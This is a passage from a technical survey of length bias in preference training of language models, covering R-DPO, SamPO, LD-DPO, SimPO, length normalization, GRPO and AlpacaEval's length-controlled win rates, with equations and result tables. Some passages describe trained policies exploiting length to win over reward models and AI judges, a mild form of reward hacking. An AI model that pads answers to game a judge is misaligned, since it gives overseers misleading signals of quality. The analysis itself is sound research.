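Learning the offset from the labels only partly solves the problem. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, replace $\alpha$ times the length gap with a learned bias for each annotator, which applies when one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. They prove that the votes determine how the annotators' biases differ but not their average. If every annotator's bias falls by some amount and the reward for long answers rises by the same amount, the predicted votes stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether long answers are better or all the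 annotators overrate them, and someone has to decide how often the trained policy should write long answers.

### What R-DPO did to quality

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each policy with the chosen answers in the datasets. R-DPO made answers much shorter than DPO did. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, it is a good sign that win rates stayed steady as answers got shorter.

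The paper's larger claim is an improvement of close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on TL;DR at equal length. These figures compare R-DPO at a low $\beta$ with ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, which kept answers short by holding the policy nearer the reference than R-DPO did. The comparison therefore shows that a length penalty controls length with less loss of quality than a strong KL penalty, as it did in the reinforcement learning experiments.

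On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers and reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). With R-DPO, length hardly rose and the win rate kept improving for two epochs. The final R-DPO policy won more often than the ordinary DPO policy, with answers about half as long.

Later tests found more losses:

- **Summaries.** On TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues found that R-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when the policy stayed close to the reference. Far from the reference, quality still declined with further optimization, possibly more than before.
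- **Multi-turn questions.** Liu, Bai and colleagues trained six models and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions graded by an AI judge. R-DPO scored below ordinary DPO for five of the six, and for four it scored below the model's own result before preference training.
- **Math and instructions.** In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, R-DPO cut the 13-billion-parameter model's answers from 372 tokens to 250, shorter than before DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school math set, was 40.7%, against 43.4% with ordinary DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy held up, but accuracy at following instructions fell from 51.8% to 46.8%.
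- **Human labels.** On MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found that R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the lengthening caused by DPO but turned the preference for long answers into one for short answers. Their own method removed about half of the lengthening without lowering judged quality.

The policy's implicit reward can still depend on length even when a penalty makes its outputs shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined the 12 penalized settings in Park and colleagues' paper. In 11 of them, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward, measured on the policy's own answers. Some of this could be because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

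### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

SamPO, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, leaves the labels alone and makes the two sums equally long. If the answers have $T_c$ and $T_r$ tokens, it draws $T_m = \min(T_c, T_r)$ tokens at random from each and adds up only their log-ratios:

$$u = \beta\sum_{t\in S_c}\rho_t^{\,c} - \beta\sum_{t\in S_r}\rho_t^{\,r}, \qquad |S_c| = |S_r| = T_m.$$

SamPO keeps every token of the shorter answer and a random sample of the same number from the longer one. In a pair with 140 and 60 tokens, it keeps 60 of the longer answer's tokens, or 43%. On average, the log-ratios of those 60 tokens sum to 60 times the longer answer's mean log-ratio, so SamPO behaves like a noisy version of averaging over tokens.

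The discarded evidence comes from all parts of the longer answer. If that answer won because it explained staling and gave advice about freezers, some of each remains, but the loss doesn't reward covering more. If it lost because of one wrong number, the sum has a 57% chance of leaving that number out.

SamPO prevented the collapse on pairs in which the preferred response was the shorter one. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the five benchmarks, which was 49.7% before training.

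| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| All | 52.0% | 52.8% |

Within each row, the data and labels are the same, so the difference in the second row comes from how the loss counts tokens. But SamPO did not improve on the starting model there, so it avoided damage but learned little from those pairs.

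SamPO's effect on length is less predictable. In the main experiments, the 13-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 339 tokens with SamPO and 372 with DPO, still well above the original 262. On Anthropic's dialogues, SamPO cut the average from 250 tokens to 113 and raised the win rate from 74% to 83%. On TL;DR, it raised the average length from 54 tokens to 70 and the win rate from 61% to 66%. Ferrara and colleagues also found that SamPO's answers on MultiPref were longer than DPO's. Equalizing the number of tokens removes the amplification caused by summing over them, but the policy can still learn to write longer answers if those win more often.

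Lu and colleagues also had people mark answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. On logic and math questions, 83.6% were acceptable after training with SamPO, compared with 73.3% after DPO and 69.5% before either kind of training. Each type of task had at least 500 questions, so the gap between SamPO and DPO is unlikely to be due to chance. This is rare evidence that a length correction can improve correctness.

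### Down-weighting the end of the longer answer

Liu, Bai and colleagues propose LD-DPO, which counts tokens by position. Let $m$ be the length of the shorter answer. The loss uses a modified log-probability,

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t\le m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_{t>m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a value of 0 ignores everything after token $m$.

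A low $\lambda$ discards evidence from the end of the longer answer. If the first 60 tokens of the answer about bread explain the starch and the next 80 give the advice about refrigerators and freezers, it removes most of what made the answer better. The policy then learns to prefer the opening of one answer to the whole of the other, though the opening may be no better. When the rejected answer is longer, the loss also barely penalizes a mistake near its end.

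Intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave the best results: 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Liu, Bai and colleagues infer that the extra text carries information about preferences, and that stronger models make better use of it. Each cell in the next table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and the average number of tokens.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
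|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 6.7%, 266 | 7.6%, 198 | 8.8%, 259 | 10.4%, 208 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 25.5%, 487 | 26.3%, 461 | 26.1%, 484 | 28.2%, 449 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 12.6%, 235 | 12.2%, 155 | 14.6%, 200 | 16.8%, 144 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 40.2%, 393 | 41.1%, 318 | 40.8%, 368 | 44.0%, 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 10.2%, 204 | 8.8%, 168 | 10.9%, 187 | 12.1%, 155 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.6%, 437 | 38.9%, 365 | 37.1%, 399 | 40.9%, 356 |

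LD-DPO had the highest win rate in every row and the shortest answers in all but the first. The researchers tried ten values of $\lambda$ for LD-DPO but list only one penalty for R-DPO, which gave LD-DPO an advantage. They appear to have picked $\lambda$ using the same benchmarks they report.

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut both answers to the length of the shorter one, which matches the extreme case $\lambda = 0$. To check whether the labels remained valid, they had a model finish each shortened answer and a reward model compare the result with the other answer. The original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the data. This shows that a good opening usually leads to a good answer, but not that the opening alone contains the reason for the label.

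With a Mistral 7B model, cutting the answers raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 24.7%, slightly above SamPO's 22.4%. With a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. The win rate on Arena-Hard's technical questions also fell, from 36.3% to 29.1%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive evidence often comes last.

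### Repeated rounds

Developers often run DPO several times. In each round, the latest policy writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and the latest policy becomes the new reference. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves in one round but not how far it moves in total. If every round reaches its optimum for the same reward, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

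This has the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by $K$. In the earlier example, a small bonus for padding multiplied the odds of the padded answer by 7.4. Three rounds would multiply them by about 400.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with three rounds of DPO, both with and without an R-DPO-style length penalty. They applied the penalty only in the second and third rounds, with $\alpha = 0.02$. The table gives results on AlpacaEval, with lengths in characters.

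| | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |

Without the penalty, answers became about four times as long, and the researchers found meaningless repetition in them. Longer answers still raised the ordinary win rate. With the penalty, length stayed near 2,000 characters in all three rounds while the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then to 50.5%.

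Resetting the reference seems to increase length less when no new answers are collected. When Lu and colleagues reset it with fixed preference pairs, average length rose from 372 tokens to 400 for the 13-billion-parameter model and fell from 422 to 403 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. New answers give the policy longer examples to learn from in each round. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* therefore resets the penalty every round, searching for the value that brings the average length gap between preferred and rejected answers closest to zero.

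The penalized rounds may have reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, the model of Liu, Zhou and colleagues scored 72.0% before training, 73.7% after the first round, which had no penalty, and 65.8% after the third. They do not give GSM8K scores for later rounds trained without a penalty, so the repeated training could have caused the drop instead.

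## Averaging the preference objective over tokens

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO all adjust DPO's sum over tokens. A simpler change is to divide each answer's sum by its number of tokens, which researchers call length normalization. An answer then no longer gains or loses just from having more terms in its sum. But averaging makes a single mistake count for less in a long answer, and it changes how closely training holds the policy to the reference.

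### Two averaged objectives

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference policy and replaces the summed log-ratio with the mean log-ratio:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Some researchers now treat the length-normalized loss as the standard version of DPO. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, for instance, uses "DPO" to mean this version unless otherwise noted.

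SimPO drops the reference policy and uses the mean log-probability of each answer:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the expression in parentheses is zero when the chosen answer's mean log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's. When the gap is smaller, the pair has more than half of its maximum weight in the gradient.

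The argument for dropping the reference model is that a trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. In *SimPO*'s experiments, the policy gave the chosen answer a lower mean log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. Training without the reference model also took about 20% less time.

SimPO resembles length-normalized DPO because, as Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) point out in *RainbowPO*, its $\gamma$ can stand in for a reference policy. Length-normalized DPO subtracts $\beta$ times the reference's gap in mean log-probability between the two answers, which differs from pair to pair. SimPO subtracts the same $\gamma$ for every pair, as if the reference always preferred the chosen answer by the same amount.

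### What averaging does to a ranking

Suppose a 100-token answer has a mean log-ratio of 0.03 and a 400-token answer has a mean of 0.01.

| Answer | Mean log-ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.03 | 3 |
| 400 tokens | 0.01 | 4 |

The sum ranks the long answer first, while the average ranks the short one first. Which ranking is right depends on what the extra 300 tokens contain. If they are filler, the sum rewards length, but if each adds a little to the answer's value, the sum counts that value and the average discards it.

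Averaging can also lower an answer's score when something useful is added. The 60-token explanation of why bread goes stale has a mean log-ratio of 0.03. Adding 80 tokens of advice about freezers, with a mean of 0.02, raises the sum from 1.8 to 3.4 but lowers the average from 0.030 to 0.024. New material raises the average only if its own mean is higher than that of the existing text.

The effect reverses when log-ratios are negative, as they often are after training. Adding 100 tokens with a log-ratio of zero to a 100-token answer raises its mean log-ratio from −0.03 to −0.015, while the sum stays at −3. So averaging favors neutral padding in answers that have become less probable than under the reference model.

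These scores affect training in a roundabout way, because the answers in a preference dataset are fixed and the policy can't pad them. What matters is the gradient, which for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\frac{1}{|y_c|}\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_r|}\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\right],$$

where $u$ is now the averaged margin. In ordinary DPO, a pair with a 400-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected one raises 400 token probabilities and lowers 100, all with the same weight. After averaging, each token of the long answer has a quarter of the weight of a token in the short one, so the two answers carry equal total weight. Like SamPO, this removes the amplification caused by summing over tokens but not the effect of labels that favor longer answers.

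### One wrong token in a long answer

Some answers lose because of a single error, such as a wrong number in a calculation. Suppose training has pushed the log-ratio of that token down to −4. Summing the log-ratios over tokens, the error lowers the total by 4 whatever the length of the answer. Averaging them, it lowers the result by 0.08 in a 50-token answer and by 0.01 in a 400-token one.

We can see how much this matters by comparing a correct answer with a copy that differs only in this one error. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 for the sum and 5 for the average makes the two methods agree at 50 tokens.

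| Length of both answers | Chance that the correct one wins, by sum | By average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 60% | 60% |
| 400 tokens | 60% | 51% |

With averaging, the implicit reward barely distinguishes the two long answers. If the one with the error is the rejected answer, averaging also weakens the correction, because the gradient on the wrong token starts at one-eighth of its strength in ordinary DPO with these settings.

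The loss doesn't distinguish errors from other tokens, however, and a very low log-ratio can fall on a harmless word. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how DPO changed the probability of each token. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in an answer was typically near −10. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, about 5% of tokens had log-ratios below −2, and more than a third of these were function words, punctuation or white space. Averaging gives such outliers less weight in long answers, whether they are noise or real mistakes.

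This trade-off is worst where correctness depends on a few tokens, as in mathematics and code. Averaging loses less in essays and general advice, where quality is spread more evenly over the text.

### A KL penalty that depends on length

DPO's derivation assumes a KL penalty with the same strength, $\beta$, for every answer. Dividing by length amounts to using $\beta/|y|$ instead. With $\beta = 5$, this is 0.05 for a 100-token answer and 0.005 for a 1,000-token one, so training constrains long answers less strongly to the reference model.

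We can work out which policy the averaged loss aims for. If training fits the preferences perfectly, the mean log-ratio times $\beta$ must equal the reward $r$ up to a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right).$$

The exponent now contains the length of the answer. If two answers both have rewards 0.05 above $c(x)$ and $\beta = 5$, the policy multiplies the probability of a 100-token answer by $e^1$, or 2.7, and that of a 400-token answer by $e^4$, or 55. If both rewards are 0.05 below $c(x)$, the factors are 0.37 and 0.02. When two answers have the same reward, the longer one's probability thus changes more in either direction. So averaging makes the implicit reward neutral about length, but not the policy it implies.

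Putting $\beta/|y|$ into the KL penalty does not by itself repair the original derivation. Solving the modified optimization problem leaves an extra term in the reward difference, $\beta(1/|y_c| - 1/|y_r|)$, which the length-normalized loss omits. The term is small for answers of ordinary length, for example 0.0375 when $\beta = 5$ and the answers are 100 and 400 tokens long.

Developers also have to choose $\beta$ again. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, raised it from 0.005 to 2 when they added length normalization to their method. This 400-fold increase is close to the average length of their training answers, about 360 tokens. An answer of average length therefore kept roughly the same effective $\beta$, while that of a 100-token answer rose to 0.02 and that of a 1,000-token answer fell to 0.002.

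Averaging helps keep the gradient from vanishing when answers are very long. Suppose both answers in a pair have 30,000 tokens, as mathematical reasoning often does, and their mean log-ratios differ by only 0.01. With a sum and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 30, so the gradient almost vanishes and the pair barely changes the policy. With an average and $\beta = 5$, the margin is 0.05 and the pair still has nearly its full weight. A developer could instead use a tiny $\beta$ with the sum, but that value would suit only pairs of similar length.

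SimPO has no KL penalty. Its developers relied on a low learning rate and varied training data to keep the policy near its starting point, and the divergence they measured stayed fairly small. They acknowledge that without a penalty, the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

### What SimPO's experiments showed

The 2024 experiments in *SimPO* used models that are now well out of date, but they made length normalization popular. The researchers removed the division by length and retrained two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. Mistral-Base started from a model fine-tuned on public chat data, and Mistral-Instruct started from a finished chat model. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled and ordinary win rates on AlpacaEval, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

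| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5%, 20.8%, 16.6% | 32.1%, 34.8%, 21.0% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9%, 13.2%, 9.4% | 19.1%, 19.7%, 16.3% |
| DPO | 15.1%, 12.5%, 10.4% | 26.8%, 24.9%, 16.3% |

Without normalization, the policies wrote long and repetitive text because training gave more weight to pairs in which the longer answer was chosen. A raw sum of log-probabilities is lower for longer answers, so these pairs tend to have lower margins, and a lower margin gives a pair more weight. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is left out, and the answers have 140 and 60 tokens. If the long answer was chosen, the margin is about −5.5 and the pair's weight is 0.996. If the short one was chosen, the margin is about +5.5 and the weight is 0.004. The policy therefore learns almost entirely from pairs in which the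 longer answer won, and it can fit them only by making long text much more probable.

Ordinary DPO doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the reference's log-probability cancels most of the effect of length. The drop from 21.5% to 11.9% therefore shows that a method without a reference needs length normalization, but not how much DPO would gain from it.

The researchers also measured the rank correlation between the length of held-out answers and their mean log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. They took the 0.82 as a sign that the policy was exploiting length. SimPO's figure was close to that of the model before preference training.

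Despite DPO's higher correlation, its answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,837 characters after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO, compared with 1,899 before either. The correlation concerns the probabilities the policy assigns to existing answers. The length of the policy's own answers depends on when it produces the token that ends them, so the correlation predicts that length poorly.

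Zhao and colleagues made the more useful comparison by adding only length normalization to the DPO loss. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tuned $\beta$ for the normalized loss. Their full method combined normalization with several other changes, and they also tested that method without normalization.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
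| DPO | 41.9% | 42.3% | 2,169 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 44.3% | 42.4% | 1,942 |
| Full method | 51.7% | 47.9% | 1,878 |
| Full method without normalization | 45.7% | 42.4% | 2,108 |

Normalization alone shortened DPO's answers by about 10% and did not change the ordinary win rate. It helped more when combined with the other changes. Removing it from that combination lowered both win rates by about six points. These figures all come from one base model and one benchmark of general instructions, so they don't measure normalization's effect on accuracy.

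### Longer reasoning after normalized DPO

Developers of reasoning models have also adopted the averaged loss. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter mathematics model to imitate a larger model's solutions, then ran one round of length-normalized DPO with $\beta = 5$ before reinforcement learning. They normalized by length so that the preference signal would not favor shorter or longer responses.

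Responses nevertheless became 19% to 59% longer on all seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows figures for three of these benchmarks before and after DPO. The researchers measured accuracy with two limits on response length.

| Benchmark | Average tokens | Accuracy, limit of about 61,000 tokens | Accuracy, limit of about 127,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 24,219 to 32,800 | 81.7% to 83.5% | 81.8% to 91.3% |
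| BeyondAIME | 39,323 to 49,517 | 57.2% to 52.3% | 59.4% to 66.0% |
| ArXivMath, May 2026 | 40,908 to 65,128 | 20.1% to 15.4% | 20.5% to 24.7% |

Accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points on all seven benchmarks with the higher limit but fell on four of them with the lower limit, probably because more responses reached the limit before giving an answer. The extra reasoning therefore helped when the limit was high enough, and a correction that kept responses from getting longer might have lowered accuracy.

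The preference pairs may explain the growth. They came from the Olmo 3 project, an open family of language models, and each pair contained one solution by a 32-billion-parameter model and one by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. If the larger model usually reasoned longer, the policy would learn to do the same whether the loss was summed or averaged. The results show that length-normalized DPO can make a model write much more, but not whether averaging limited the growth, because Prignano and colleagues did not train a version with the summed loss for comparison.

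### Adding a regularizer or an uncertainty scale

Averaging controls how length affects the comparison between two answers, but it doesn't control how probable either answer is. Both answers' averages can fall during training as long as the gap between them widens. Probability then shifts from these two answers to answers that nobody compared, some of which may be worse.

Im and colleagues add a penalty to stop this. They write $\bar\pi(y\mid x)$ for $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and penalize changes in the total for the pair:

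$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_c\mid x) + \bar\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

The policy can still move probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one, but the penalty grows if their total probability rises or falls. The penalty, too, uses length-normalized probabilities, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks exponentially with its length and the penalty would otherwise react to tiny changes.

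They combined this penalty with length-normalized DPO and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On seven benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning, ordinary DPO lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 3.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.6 for OLMo-7B-SFT. The new method lowered it by 1.0 point for Mistral and raised it by 3.0 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. This is encouraging evidence about correctness, but the method adds both the penalty and averaging, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from averaging.

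On AlpacaEval, the researchers compared the averaged loss with and without the penalty, and the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points. These differences are too small to mean much, because the same method's score varies by more than that within the paper. With Mistral, the regularized method scores 25.5% in the main results and 22.1% in this comparison.

Other researchers have combined averaging with information about how strongly people preferred an answer. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use datasets in which annotators also recorded the strength of each preference. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two mean log-ratios, their margin is

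$$u = \frac{\beta\,\Delta - m}{q(x)},$$

where $m$ is larger for stronger preferences and $q(x)$ is a scale that a small network learns for each prompt. The researchers intend a large $q(x)$ to mark prompts on which preferences are less certain, and it makes the loss less sensitive to those pairs.

Their experiments separate the effect of averaging from that of the learned scale. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four ways and compared the results with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, using a Skywork reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against DPO, counting each tie as half a win.

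| | Summed log-ratios | Averaged log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Same scale for every prompt | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| Learned scale | 55.8% | 65.3% |

Averaging alone added about two points, which is within the margin of error, but with the learned scale it added almost ten. A possible reason, according to their theory, is that when log-ratios are summed, a prompt whose answers vary widely in length can get a larger scale even if people's preferences about it are no less certain. Averaging removes that distortion.

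On AlpacaEval, the final policy's length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the learned scale, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. Its answers were about 4% shorter than DPO's, so a preference for length can't explain its lead over DPO. The researchers trained each policy only once. They also did not retune every competing method, which may be why SimPO did worse than DPO here.

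### Evidence against averaging

Huang and colleagues found that length normalization made their method worse on two of three benchmarks. Their method gives some tokens more weight than others. They show the starting model both answers, ask it which is better, and record how much attention it pays to each token when it gives its verdict. These attention scores become weights $a_t$ that add up to 1 for each answer, and the implicit reward is

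$$\beta\,|y|\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} a_t\,\rho_t,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$. The factor $|y|$ makes this a weighted version of DPO's sum. Removing it leaves a weighted average. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct both ways, with the change in $\beta$ described above.

| Implicit reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, ordinary | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
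| Weighted sum | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Weighted average | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

Only the length-controlled win rate improved. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a Llama model when they cut both answers to the same length.

The researchers suggest that the averaged loss is the wrong objective, because it maximizes the average reward per token instead of the answer's total reward. Averaging also dilutes errors, which could contribute because technical answers often depend on a few tokens. A less worrying explanation is that the answers became shorter. Arena-Hard does not correct for length, and in *SimPO* a competing method whose answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's sometimes scored higher on that benchmark.

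The drop on Arena-Hard may also be specific to this method. When Huang and colleagues tested SimPO, it scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, by 8.5 points with one starting model and 1.0 point with the other. It scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench with both models, but that benchmark is small and separates methods poorly. An AI judge scored all these tests, so they don't settle whether averaging makes answers less accurate.

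### Dividing by length in GRPO

The same division appears in reinforcement learning, where it has a different effect. The original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. Leaving out the limits on the size of updates, the gradient for a group of $G$ answers with advantages $A_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

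Without division by the answer's length, every token would have the weight $A_i$. Dividing by length has the same effect on training as dividing the whole answer's advantage by its length. For example, a group might have two correct attempts at a problem, which earn 1, and two wrong ones, which earn 0. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.5 for the correct attempts and −0.5 for the wrong ones.

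| Attempt | Advantage | Weight per token after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +0.5 | +0.000125 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.000125 |

The long wrong attempt gets a quarter of the short one's penalty per token. Training therefore favors shorter answers among correct ones and longer answers among wrong ones, although the reward is the same for both lengths. Liu and colleagues identified this problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Because of it, answers can grow longer during reinforcement learning even when the reward has no length bias. The same arithmetic applies to a learned reward, so a long answer that scores badly gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one with the same score.

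One remedy is to add up the loss over all the answers in a batch and divide once by the total number of tokens. Within the batch, each token's weight then depends only on its answer's advantage. Prignano and colleagues used this version for Limite 1B. They note that it also introduces a length-related bias, though they prefer this bias to the other one. For example, a batch of long answers has more tokens in total, so each token counts for less than in a batch of short answers. Dividing by a fixed number would avoid this.

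Limite's responses to AIME 2026 problems averaged 32,800 tokens after DPO and 19,502 after the first run of reinforcement learning. The change in normalization may not have caused the drop, because the run also cut off responses at about 61,000 tokens and gave no reward to those that had not reached an answer by then. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.5% under the lower length limit but fell from 91.3% to 88.5% under the higher one, so some of the reasoning the model no longer wrote had been useful.

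The order in which answers enter training can also create a length bias. A trainer can save time by using each group of answers as soon as it is complete, but groups of short answers finish first, so they would make up too much of the training data. Prignano and colleagues instead waited for a large set of groups to finish before training on any of them.

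## Length-controlled win rates

SimPO's scores and many other results in earlier sections are length-controlled win rates. Researchers report them because a policy can raise its ordinary win rate just by writing more. Dubois and colleagues introduced the measure by adding a statistical correction for length to AlpacaEval. The correction needs only the judge's verdicts and the lengths of the answers, so it works even with a closed model as the judge. But longer answers often contain more useful content, so length and content are as hard to separate here as in a reward model.

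### Predicting a win at equal length

AlpacaEval's designers initially chose not to correct for length because human raters, like the GPT-4 judge, preferred longer answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on one set of human comparisons, people chose the longer answer 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit the judge's preference, and longer answers were an easy way to move up the rankings.

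The correction asks what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A logistic regression predicts the chance that the judge prefers tested model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\big(\Delta_x/s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference over all instructions. The tanh function limits the ratio $\Delta_x / s$ to between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer gets 0.76 and one three standard deviations longer gets 0.995, so additional length has less and less effect. The last part accounts for the difficulty of the instruction,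 $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the 805 instructions:

$$100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big].$$

For example, suppose the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.2 and the length coefficient $\phi_m$ is 0.8. When the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. The total is 0.41, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 60%. Removing the length term leaves −0.2, which corresponds to a controlled win rate of 45%.

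The method estimates the difficulty of each instruction once, using data from many models. It then fits the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. The result still behaves like a win rate, so if one model scores 60% against another, the second scores 40% against the first.

### Asking for shorter and longer answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell in the table gives the raw win rate and then the length-controlled one, both against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

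| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 21.6% | 15.8%, 30.2% | 23.2%, 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |

The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and nearly eliminated Mixtral's. It narrowed the other two ranges much less, from 14 points to 12 for the older GPT-4 model and from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1. Those two models' scores became more stable mainly in relative terms, because their controlled rates were higher.

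A concise answer may leave out something useful and should then lose more often, so a perfectly flat score isn't necessarily the goal. We can't determine from this test how much of the original range came from length bias and how much from such omissions.

The second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, whose voters ask their own questions and don't know which models are answering. Over 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the result is suggestive but could be due to chance.

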